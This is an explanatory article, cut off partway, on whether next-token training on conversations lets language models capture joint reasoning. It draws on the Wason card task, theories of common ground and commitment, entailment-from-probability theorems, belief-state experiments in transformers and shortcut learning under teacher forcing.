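# Can next-token training on human dialogue capture the structure of joint reasoning?

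## Joint reasoning, dialogue and next-token training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which token, or small piece of text, comes next. Developers train it on trillions of tokens, some of which come from conversations, such as forum threads, interviews, transcripts of hearings and dialogue in novels. In some of those conversations, people work something out together. One person offers a reason, another objects, someone concedes, and the group may reach a conclusion that none of them held at the start.

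In joint reasoning, two or more parties reach a conclusion by offering, questioning, accepting and withdrawing reasons. Researchers disagree about how much of this a model can learn from prediction alone. Some argue that predicting such conversations well requires modelling the reasoning behind them. Others expect a model to learn mainly how arguments sound, because that is enough for most predictions. A third group, drawing on philosophy, says that reasoning with others means answering for what one says, and doubts that prediction by itself can amount to that.

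### The card task

In 1968, the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that shows joint reasoning on a small scale. Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to work out which cards they need to turn over to find out whether each of these cards with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule puts no condition on consonants. People find the 4 hard, but it is also irrelevant because neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it would break the rule.

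Most people get this wrong. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments, 104 of which used an abstract rule like this one. Among the four standard selections they counted, 39% were the equivalent of A and 4, 36% were A alone, and 19% were the correct pair. When the rule was about what people may do, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, 64% were correct, although the correct choice has the same logical form.

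In the same analysis, Ragni and colleagues compared each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones, in which imaginary participants picked every card independently at the real rates. The real selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, so people do not decide card by card. Only two theories were specific enough to predict how often each selection occurs, and the one Johnson-Laird and Wason proposed in 1970 fit better. In that theory, a person's selection depends on how well they understand that only a potential counterexample matters. One person can pass that insight to another by argument, which makes the task useful for studying groups. DeliData is a corpus of group discussions of the task.

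### One conversation, marked twice

Suppose that Ruth, Tom and Ines have to agree on an answer. Ruth begins (turn 1), "Which ones do we turn? I'd say A and 4." Tom asks (turn 2), "The 4? Why?" Ruth answers (turn 3), "Because there has to be a vowel behind it." Ines objects (turn 4), "But suppose there's a K behind it. That wouldn't break the rule." Tom says (turn 5), "Good point, and a vowel behind the 7 would." Ruth replies (turn 6), "OK, then I drop the 4. A and 7." Ines says (turn 7), "Agreed."

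| Turn | Surface pattern | Inferential structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Ruth | A question, then a proposal | Ruth takes on two claims: A needs turning, and so does 4 |
| 2, Tom | A short question that repeats a word | Tom claims nothing; Ruth now owes a reason for the 4, though not for the A |
| 3, Ruth | An answer that opens with "because" | Ruth adds a claim, that even numbers must have vowels behind them; it supports turning the 4, and it misreads the rule |
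| 4, Ines | An objection that opens with "but" | A counterexample defeats Ruth's reason for the 4 and leaves the A alone |
| 5, Tom | Praise, then an addition | Tom accepts the counterexample and gives a reason for turning the 7 |
| 6, Ruth | "OK", then a new proposal | Ruth withdraws the 4, and with it her claim from turn 3; she takes on the 7 for Tom's reason |
| 7, Ines | Agreement at the end | All three now accept A and 7 |

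A surface pattern is a regularity in wording or turn order that a model can learn without tracking which claims follow from which. For example, questions get answers, objections often open with "but", and someone who has just said "good point" rarely goes on to disagree. Inferential structure is how the claims in a dialogue support, conflict with and depend on one another, and who is committed to which claims.

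Suppose Ines instead said at turn 4, "But suppose there's a K behind it. That would break the rule." Her remark would be false, and it would give a reason for turning over the 4 card. If Ruth still answered by dropping the 4, her reply would make no sense, yet every entry under "surface pattern" would stay the same.

Researchers also label real conversations for inferential structure. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied groups of three people who used a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. Annotators labelled moves such as statements, acceptances and doubts, and these labels determined how each claim moved between three lists: open questions, claims with some evidence, and facts that everyone accepted. In one group, a participant said the red and blue blocks looked about equal, and another replied "yeah, I suppose",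 which made the equality an agreed fact. The first participant then said each block weighed 10 grams. The reply was "wait, let's see", so that claim stayed on the list of claims with some evidence.

Two annotators reached only moderate agreement on these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The groups also settled matters partly through gestures and the tilt of the scale, which a transcript of their words does not record.

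### Commitment, common ground and score

In the study of dialogue, a commitment is a claim that a speaker has made and that others may ask them to defend or withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) treats it as a relation between the person who makes the commitment, the person they owe it to, and its content. Ruth owes her reasons to Tom and Ines, but not to someone listening at the door. Her commitment does not depend on what she believes. Even if she named the 4 only to get the discussion going, Tom could still ask her why. The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his account of language on such commitments.

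In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. People can accept a proposition without believing it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a guest at a party mentions "the man drinking a martini". Her listener knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he doesn't correct her because he can tell which man she means. The beliefs about what others accept and believe distinguish common ground from information that people merely happen to share. If Ruth and Tom had each worked out in private that the 7 matters, both would have known it, but neither could have relied on it in conversation.

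It is disputed whether anyone really has this endless stack of beliefs, and the answer affects what to look for in a language model. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the mentalist view, common ground consists of mental states, and the entry finds the arguments for an infinite stack of them weak. On normative views, it consists of reasons or commitments, which can stack without limit because nobody has to think them all. It makes sense to look for something like common ground among a model's internal states if the mentalists are right, but those states could at best keep track of common ground if it consists of what people owe one another.

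People can also be wrong about their common ground, so in *Finding Common Ground*, Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) kept a separate record for each speaker when they annotated telephone calls between friends and relatives. In one call, a speaker suggests that the other has been "leading the life of Reilly", and the other says no. The annotators had to read ahead to this answer to record what the second speaker believed before answering. A model that reads from left to right has no access to the answer at that point, so it can only treat both answers as possible.

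People add new material to their common ground through a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. A speaker presents an utterance, and the partner gives evidence of having understood it well enough for current purposes. In one recorded exchange they discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, he had uttered his question but did not succeed in asking it until this side exchange was over. Grounding acts are utterances that check or build shared understanding, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgments. Tom's "The 4?" is partly a grounding act. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, annotated dialogues for these acts.

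Clark and Brennan call the partner's response "acceptance", but it shows understanding rather than agreement. The same "yeah" can mean "I follow you" or "I think you're right", and only the second meaning adds a claim to what the group has settled.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared the state of a conversation to the score in baseball. In a broad sense, a baseball score is seven numbers that cover runs, inning, strikes, balls and outs. The old score and the players' actions together determine the new score, and the score determines what counts as correct play. A conversation's score has parts such as sets of presupposed propositions. What a speaker says changes the score, which helps to determine what the next speaker may acceptably say. *Scorekeeping* (2018) adds commitment to this picture. On its account, a speaker who asserts something both proposes an addition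 to the common ground and takes on a commitment, and a single score can record both.

Lewis also noticed where the comparison with baseball fails. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, but when a speaker says something that needs a missing presupposition, that presupposition usually takes effect as long as nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation, and it happens in the card discussion. Ines says that a K behind the 4 wouldn't break the rule, which counts against turning the 4 only if the sole reason to turn a card is that it might break the rule. Nobody has said this, but Tom and Ruth don't object, so it becomes a shared assumption, and Tom's reason for turning the 7 depends on it. Some of what governs the conversation is therefore never stated in the transcript.

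The conversational state at a given turn consists of the open questions, the accepted claims and the latest values of anything that has changed. After turn 4, for example, the A is still accepted, the 4 has lost its support and nobody has yet mentioned the 7.

Following all this takes some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want and to use that knowledge. Markowska and colleagues treat common ground as one aspect of this ability, since common ground includes what a speaker thinks the other person believes. Ruth never says she has read the rule backwards, but Ines infers it from one remark about the 4 and picks an example that exposes the mistake.

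### What next-token training does

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens that in fact come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

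Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of predicted tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to lower $L$.

If a model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.6 after Ruth's words "OK, then I drop the" at turn 6, that position adds $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ to the sum. If the model gives it 0.1, the position adds 2.30. The "OK" and the full stop have the same weight in the average as the "4". The formula has no term for speakers or reasons, so a model can learn about them only insofar as they affect the probability of some token.

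Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, layer by layer. In next-token training, no one specifies what these activations should represent, and any information they come to carry is there because it helped lower the loss. Researchers can record and change the activations, so they can test whether those after turn 4 differ depending on whether the 4 is still under consideration.

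During this training, the next token the model receives is always the one in the text, whatever it predicted for Tom's reply, so the model never takes a turn in the conversation. When someone later uses the trained model to generate text, a program instead picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The kind of dialogue in the training text also matters. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) report that people invited to chat about anything mostly made small talk. This was true of nearly all the conversations they had examined with an early Google chatbot, and of comparison chats between randomly paired Google employees. People seem to need a shared purpose before they go much beyond small talk with a stranger. A training corpus could therefore contain a lot of dialogue but little joint reasoning.

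### Base models and assistants

A base model is trained only on next-token prediction. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which takes several forms. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. Preference optimization makes the model more likely to produce responses that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model based on scores for its outputs.

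The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose pre-training includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (machine-generated) text. The models then go through a middle stage with the same next-token objective, on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, with data mixed in from agentic tasks, in which a model acts step by step. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally go through such a stage. A model that has finished it is still a base model by the definition above, but "trained on human dialogue" describes it only loosely. If some of the synthetic text came from finished assistants, the model may already have learned some of their conversational habits through next-token prediction.

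Current assistants have been trained both to predict text and to produce responses that raters prefer, so we cannot tell from their behaviour alone what they learned from prediction. Suppose an assistant joins the card discussion and asks "Why the 4?" before agreeing to anything. It may have learned this from millions of recorded conversations, or from raters who preferred such responses. Skantze and Doğruöz give an early example of how strongly training on raters' preferences can affect responses. When asked for its favourite sport, ChatGPT answered that as a language model it had no personal preferences, an answer most people in the training text would not have given.

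A fairer test compares the same model at different stages of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies saved versions of a model from every major stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their final versions, and follows three of the six through the intermediate stages. Those six models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest assistants.

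### Three senses of "capture"

To say that a model captures the structure of joint reasoning may be a claim about prediction, about representation or about participation.

A model predicts a dialogue well if it gives high probability to what people actually say next, such as "4" after "I drop the" at turn 6. This is different from reasoning well. If Ruth is a typical participant, the figures from Ragni and colleagues imply that a good predictor should give "A and 4" about twice the probability of the correct answer, "A and 7", for her opening proposal. Success late in the discussion is also ambiguous, because the puzzle is famous and a model may predict "A and 7" at the end from having seen the solution many times in training.

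A claim about representation is a claim about the model's hidden activations. For it to be true, the activations after turn 4 must encode the conversational state, including the fact that the objection removed the support for the 4 but not for the A. Whether the model's output depends on this information is a separate question, since a model could encode it without using it.

Participation means contributing to the discussion. In Tom's place, a competent participant asks about the 4 instead of accepting it without question, and gives up a choice because a counterexample defeats it, not because two other people disagree. The partner is live and may say things that no transcript contains. This kind of competence doesn't require skill at prediction. A programmer could hand-write a tutoring program containing the solution and the usual mistakes, and it might guide Ruth to the 7 very well without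 estimating what she would say next.

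## The view that predicting dialogue requires modelling the reasoning behind it

One argument is that a model that predicts a discussion well enough must keep track of what the speakers believe and what they think follows from each other's remarks, because what they say next depends on both. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote a well-known version from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. They call this intuition natural but not formal.

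Part of this view can be stated formally. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each text. If people tend to continue two conversations differently, a perfect predictor must assign different probabilities to their continuations, so its computation must distinguish the two conversations.

In the card discussion, Ines's objection has a correct version, that a K behind the 4 wouldn't break the rule, and a confused version, that it would. As an illustration, suppose that the two versions are equally common in the training text, and that speakers in Ruth's position drop the 4 in 90% of cases after the correct objection and in 20% after the confused one. A model that can't tell the versions apart does best by predicting a 55% chance of dropping the 4 after either one, which gives an average loss of 0.69 at the point where the text reveals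 Ruth's choice. A model that can tell them apart can reduce that loss to 0.41.

A model could get all of that gain from the word "wouldn't". But Ines could say the same thing about the 7: "Suppose there's a K behind it. That wouldn't break the rule." This is true, but it gives no reason to drop the 7, because a vowel behind it would break the rule. The more varied the conversations in the training text, the fewer such cues remain reliable. On this view, a model that keeps improving will eventually have to work out which cards could reveal a counterexample.

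The gain is small, though. In a conversation of 100 tokens, reducing the loss on one token by 0.28 lowers the average loss by less than 0.003. Sceptics doubt that training reliably finds gains like this when easier ones are available.

### Entailment from the frequencies of texts

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a theory that Merrill had worked out two years earlier with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen. The theory's main results concern entailment, which holds between two sentences when the second is true whenever the first is. Under strong assumptions about speakers, anyone who knows how often each text occurs can work out which sentences entail which.

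The simplest version starts with a set of possible worlds, where each world $w$ has probability $p(w)$. Let $[x]$ be the set of worlds in which sentence $x$ is true. Then $x$ entails $y$ when every world in $[x]$ is also in $[y]$. A truthful speaker knows which world is real and picks sentences one at a time, at random, from those that are true in that world. The text stops when the speaker picks the end mark, which counts as true in every world.

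If $n(w)$ sentences are true in world $w$, including the end mark, the speaker picks any particular one of them with probability $1/n(w)$. The probability that a text begins with $x$ and then $y$ is therefore

$$p(xy) = \sum_{w \in [x] \cap [y]} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

For a text that begins by saying $x$ twice, the sum covers every world in $[x]$. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the worlds where $x$ is true and $y$ is false:

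$$p(xx) - p(xy) = \sum_{w \in [x],\ w \notin [y]} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

The terms in this sum can't be negative, so they can't cancel. The difference is zero only if no world with positive probability makes $x$ true and $y$ false, which is what entailment means. So $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$.

For example, suppose someone has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, with equal probability. The language has the sentences "at least two", "at least one" and "none", plus the end mark.

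| Cats | What the speaker can truthfully pick | Number of options | Probability of this world and a given pair of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "none", end mark | 2 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 1 | "at least one", end mark | 2 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 2 | "at least two", "at least one", end mark | 3 | 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36 |
| 3 | "at least two", "at least one", end mark | 3 | 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36 |

Let $x$ be "at least two" and $y$ be "at least one". $p(xy)$ and $p(xx)$ are both the sum of the last two rows, 1/18, so $x$ entails $y$. $p(yx)$ is also 1/18, or 8/144, but $p(yy)$ includes the world with one cat and comes to 17/144, so "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two".

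The same numbers can be read as predictions of the next sentence, which can be made without access to the cats. After "at least two", a perfect predictor gives "at least one" and a repetition of "at least two" a probability of one third each. After "at least one", it gives a repetition 40% and "at least two" 19%. It never predicts "none" after either.

### Speakers who avoid saying too much

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers try to give as much relevant information as they can without saying too much. In the second version of the theory, a speaker who has already said $x$ goes on to say $y$ with probability

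$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(i(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here $i$ is how much information $y$ gives a listener who has already heard $x$, and $c$ is the effort of saying $y$, which is greater for long or complicated sentences.

If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ tells the listener nothing new. Stopping tells them nothing new either, so only cost decides between the two. If saying $y$ costs 2 units more than stopping, for example, the speaker is $\exp(-2)$, or about 14%, as likely to say it as to stop. The same holds for someone who has just said $y$ and might repeat it. Comparing the two cases therefore gives a test that doesn't require knowing the costs:

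$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

Entailment guarantees this equality, but equality alone doesn't establish entailment. The two sides can also be equal when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$, according to an erratum to the original proof that Merrill and colleagues report. This can happen because the ratios average over worlds, so a large gain in information in the few worlds where both sentences are true can make up for losses elsewhere. The simpler theorem about truthful speakers doesn't have this problem because none of its terms can be negative.

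The 2022 work also proves a far more general result, which covers any relation between the meanings of two sentences, such as conflict. If changing which sentences stand in that relation always changes the probability of at least one text, then some function of the text probabilities determines exactly which pairs of sentences stand in the relation. This may be the best formal support for the optimal-prediction argument, since what people mean clearly affects what they write. But the proof doesn't show how to find the function, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

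There is also the question of how much text the Gricean test would take. For someone who simply counts how often each text occurs, the estimated number of training sentences is about

$$n \approx 1280 \times 21^{\,\ell+1}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the sentences in words. That gives roughly $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, about as much data as GPT-3's training set, and more than $10^{17}$ for ten-word ones. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21.

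A language model needs less text than raw counts do because it can generalize from texts it has seen to texts it hasn't. In a simulation with three possible worlds, even a simple model that looked only at the previous two utterances separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. But the test also depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of saying the same thing twice, and speakers who avoid redundancy almost never repeat themselves. A model could therefore estimate $p(yy)$ badly with hardly any effect on its loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the test will work.

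### What the probabilities of real models contain

Merrill and colleagues tried the Gricean test on models from several families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They scored each sentence pair by the difference between the logarithms of the equation's two sides. A score near zero should indicate entailment, and a higher score its absence. The pairs came from four standard collections that people had labelled for entailment, and from sets the researchers built to test particular constructions.

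The scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on the four collections. Across saved versions of Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, performance rose during training, with a sharp increase on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. These results fit the view that models learn something about meaning because it helps them predict text.

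But entailed pairs scored higher than the others, whereas the theory predicts they should score lower. The models assigned a higher probability to a statement when it already followed from what the speaker had said. Only some constructions, mainly sentences with "and" or "or" and sentences about numbers, tended to fit the theory's prediction.

To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences in real text that followed from the five sentences before them. Their share ranged from 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news stories, whereas a Gricean speaker should produce them less than once in 10,000 sentences. About 44% were repetitions, as when a reviewer who found a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon". Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one Wikipedia article, the writer argues that an extinct animal can't belong to one group, because it was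 neither a carnivore nor one of the exceptions, then concludes that it very likely belongs to another.

This second kind of redundancy matters more for joint reasoning. Stating conclusions is a large part of reasoning together, even though a conclusion adds no information for an ideal listener, who would already have worked it out. A speaker model that treats every entailed sentence as pointless therefore leaves out much of the relevant behaviour.

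Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for the reversed sign. If people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, repeating the first sentence several times in the test should restore the original sign, but it didn't. If an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, entailed sentences can become more likely, and the sign could flip. This account doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The researchers also can't rule out that the models misestimate some of the probabilities.

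The reversal weakens the support for the theory. The models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, but the researchers used labelled examples, not the theorem, to learn which way to read it. Entailed sentences also often reuse words from the sentences that entail them, and this alone can lead a model to assign them a high probability. The researchers controlled for sentence length, but that does not rule out an effect of shared words.

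Contradictions are a better test because two sentences can share most of their words and still contradict each other. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that four newer models gave to the words of a second sentence after the first, usually with the two joined in the frame "Since ..., therefore ...". The models were from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and had 3 or 4 billion parameters.

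In sentence pairs from a standard collection, words in contradictory sentences were less expected on average. When a contradictory and a non-contradictory pair were picked at random, the contradictory one had the less expected words 67% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. For simple facts, such as the capital of Malta, this measure separated the two kinds of pair almost perfectly. But the false sentences were surprising even without the first sentence, so the models' existing knowledge explains much of that result.

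After "John is not in the kitchen", the Llama model still rated "kitchen" among the most likely words to complete "John is in the", even within the "since ... therefore" frame. Shi and colleagues attribute such errors partly to a tendency to favour words that have just appeared. The model made a similar mistake after "John is in the bedroom", but when they asked it directly about that pair of sentences, it recognized the contradiction. Next-word probabilities can therefore understate what a model can work out, so weak results on tests like these don't show that the relevant information is missing.

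### Predictive belief states

Shai and colleagues start from computational mechanics, the mathematical study of what it takes to predict a process as well as possible, rather than from a theory of how people speak. They treat text as the output of a process with hidden states. At each step the process emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. In the card discussion, the hidden state might include what Ruth currently thinks about the 4.

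A predictor sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is its predictive belief state. When a new token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $\eta$ into a new one:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in a given state, emits $x$ and moves to another given state. The denominator is the sum of the numbers in the numerator, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

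One of their examples is a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. Someone who begins reading at an arbitrary point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit they see is a 1. It is either the fixed 1 (weight 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (weight 1/6), so the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If they then see a 0, the digit after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

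After reading 1 and then 0, the reader should give the next digit a 1/2 probability of being 0, the same as before reading anything. If the next digit is a 1, a reader who has already seen 1 and 0 can be sure that a random digit follows and should again give 0 a probability of 1/2, while a reader who had seen nothing before that 1 should give it 2/3. A predictor that treated the two situations as the same, because they give the same prediction for the next token, would give the wrong probability for the token after that.

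This is the main reason to expect next-token training to reward information about the more distant future. In a conversation, too, Ruth's silent decision to give up on the 4 may not affect what Tom says next, but it affects what she says on her next turn.

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial processes to test whether they learn such belief states. In one experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle. According to the theory, these points should form an intricate fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the model's 64 activations to the triangle that reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state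 went with which text.

A second process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95), but not the distances between next-digit predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). So this model represented distinctions between belief states even when they did not affect its next prediction. These distinctions were spread over several layers, so the researchers could recover them well only by combining all the layers.

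These results describe what training produced, which optimal prediction doesn't strictly require. To predict optimally, a recurrent network must keep everything relevant to the future in the summary it carries forward as it reads. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could recover a distinction later instead of storing it now. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solved the second task perfectly, even though the belief states were not linearly readable in it.

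Later work has made this point more precise. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts everything that follows as well as the full text does. It has transformers predict their own next hidden state to encourage them to form such a summary. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that a summary can be sufficient for predicting the next token but not longer stretches of text, and proves that a perfect next-token predictor can still drift badly if it runs on its own hidden states without emitting tokens.

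*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that belief states also appear in recurrent networks. It interprets attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, as moving information to build these states. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) studies a transformer trained on poker games, where other players' cards are hidden. The probability of any future event is an average of its probabilities under each possible state of the game, weighted by the belief state. Predictions are therefore linear in the belief state, which makes linear probes a sensible way to search for it.

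### From small processes to a language model

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. Natural language has vastly more hidden states than a model has dimensions, so a language model could hold at most a compressed version of its belief state. The theory doesn't yet predict what information the compression would preserve. If inferential structure affects only a few tokens per conversation, it could be among the first things lost. Shai and colleagues also showed that the belief states were present but did not test whether the network contains a mechanism that performs Bayesian updates.

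Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar structure in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model with 9 billion parameters. Levinson used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations down into simpler features, then looked for groups of features that fit a triangle or tetrahedron. Each corner might correspond to one hidden state, and points in between to uncertainty among the states.

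Thirteen groups were promising enough to test. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. None of the three random comparison groups passed this test. Levinson then pushed the activations towards one corner or another and checked whether the generated text changed accordingly. The results agreed with the predictive test in only one group. That group seems to separate first-person from third-person text, and its steering score of 0.42 was not far above one random group's 0.36.

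Levinson describes this as preliminary evidence, mainly because no one has labelled ordinary text with the hidden states that such shapes are supposed to represent. The groups in this study appear to track features such as grammatical role, formality and sentence complexity. None appears to track who has accepted which claim, though the search covered only one layer of one model and wasn't designed to find such groups. Experiments that probe large models for particular beliefs give more direct evidence.

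### What changes with two speakers

The entailment theorems describe texts that each have a single author, whose beliefs can differ from those of other authors but stay the same throughout the text. Merrill and colleagues searched for redundancy in sources such as books, encyclopedia articles and reviews, which are also mostly the work of one writer at a time. Joint reasoning involves at least two sets of beliefs, which the participants are trying to change.

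In the cat example, suppose Ruth and Ines each have an opinion about the number of cats, and each says only what she believes. If their opinions always match, the earlier calculations hold. If their opinions are independent, then after Ruth says "at least two", Ines will say "at least two" with probability 1/6 and "at least one" with probability 7/24. The theorem requires these probabilities to be equal, so the test misses the entailment. Ines will also contradict Ruth by saying "none" with probability 1/8, whereas a single truthful speaker never contradicts herself.

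Real partners are somewhere in between, and their position changes as they talk. Also, if one person says "A and 7" twice, the second time is redundant, but if Ruth says it and Ines repeats it, Ines has accepted the claim, and it is becoming part of their common ground. In a dialogue, $p(yy)$ largely measures how often people agree, so it can no longer serve as a baseline for saying nothing new.

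A version for two speakers would need a separate set of beliefs for each speaker and a rule for how one person's remark changes the other's beliefs. The rule would have to distinguish between questions, objections and acceptances, since they have different effects. It would also have to distinguish what a speaker believes from what they have committed to. If speakers choose their words with the listener in mind, as Grice thought, each also needs an estimate of what the other already accepts.

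Following each speaker separately could recover a test for entailment. Ruth shouldn't deny "at least one" until she has withdrawn "at least two". A perfect predictor of such conversations would give her denial a very low probability before the withdrawal and a higher one afterwards, whatever Ines had said in the meantime. Such a theorem would have to specify when a speaker still stands by a claim, which depends on the state of the conversation and not just on the two sentences.

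The belief-state framework can cover several speakers because the hidden state can include anything that affects the text. Shai and colleagues suggest that a model reading text from many users has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. In a dialogue, it would have to do this for two people at once, and their states depend on each other.

Representing this kind of dependence can take many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that combined the output of five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent, about 11 dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation in the models' activations, even when the models had room for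 many more.

Tracking the hidden states separately loses no information as long as they stay independent once the tokens are known. But suppose Tom tells Ruth, "We're reading the rule the same way." An observer who trusts him but doesn't know whether their reading is correct might give each of them a 50% chance of having misread the rule. Those separate probabilities leave out the fact that Tom and Ruth are either both right or both wrong. An observer who kept only those probabilities and then learned that Ruth had misread the rule would still give Tom a 50% chance of having misread it, when that chance should now be 100%.

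Common ground consists largely of links like this between what different people accept. In the same 2026 study, the researchers also added noise that made the hidden processes depend on each other from the observer's point of view. The models still learned the separate version first, within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded to recover some of the missing links. When it was weak, they stayed close to the separate version, even though this made their predictions worse. If large models behave the same way, they would learn what each speaker thinks before they learn how the speakers' views depend on each other, and they might never fully learn that dependence. So far, the evidence comes only from small networks and artificial sequences.

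Some of what joint reasoning depends on is also missing from the transcript. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves upper limits on how well anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance without its context. The limits apply even to languages in which the utterance and its context together always determine the meaning. They also hold for any way of representing the utterance, so a larger model can't exceed them. The study covers artificial languages, colour naming, and Mandarin sentences that leave out a pronoun, where the listener has to work out who the sentence is about.

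Earlier and later turns in a transcript supply some of the missing context. If Tom points at a card and says "let's turn that one", everyone at the table knows which card he means, but his words are the same whether it is the 4 or the 7. Ruth's answer may show which it is. If it doesn't, even a perfect predictor of transcripts can only divide its probability between the two cards.

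## The view that next-token training rewards shortcuts

Even if a perfect predictor of conversations would have to follow the reasoning in them, training may not produce anything close to one. Models tend to lower the loss first by learning easy regularities, and sceptics expect them to stop improving long before they learn how the inferences are structured.

### Answers that the training text gives away

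In teacher forcing, a model in training always reads the true text, not its own guesses. This makes training faster and more stable, but the true text can contain so much of an answer that the model can predict the rest without reasoning.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a small task to show this. Several paths lead out from a start node without branching again, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the paths are 5→2→9→1 and 5→7→4→8, and the goal is 8. The model is given the six links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and should answer 5, 7, 4, 8. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 4 leads to 8, only 7 leads to 4, and 7 comes straight after the start.

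In training, though, the model has already read 5 and 7 when it predicts 4, so it only has to find the link that begins with 7. This lookup works at every step except the first, where two links begin with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

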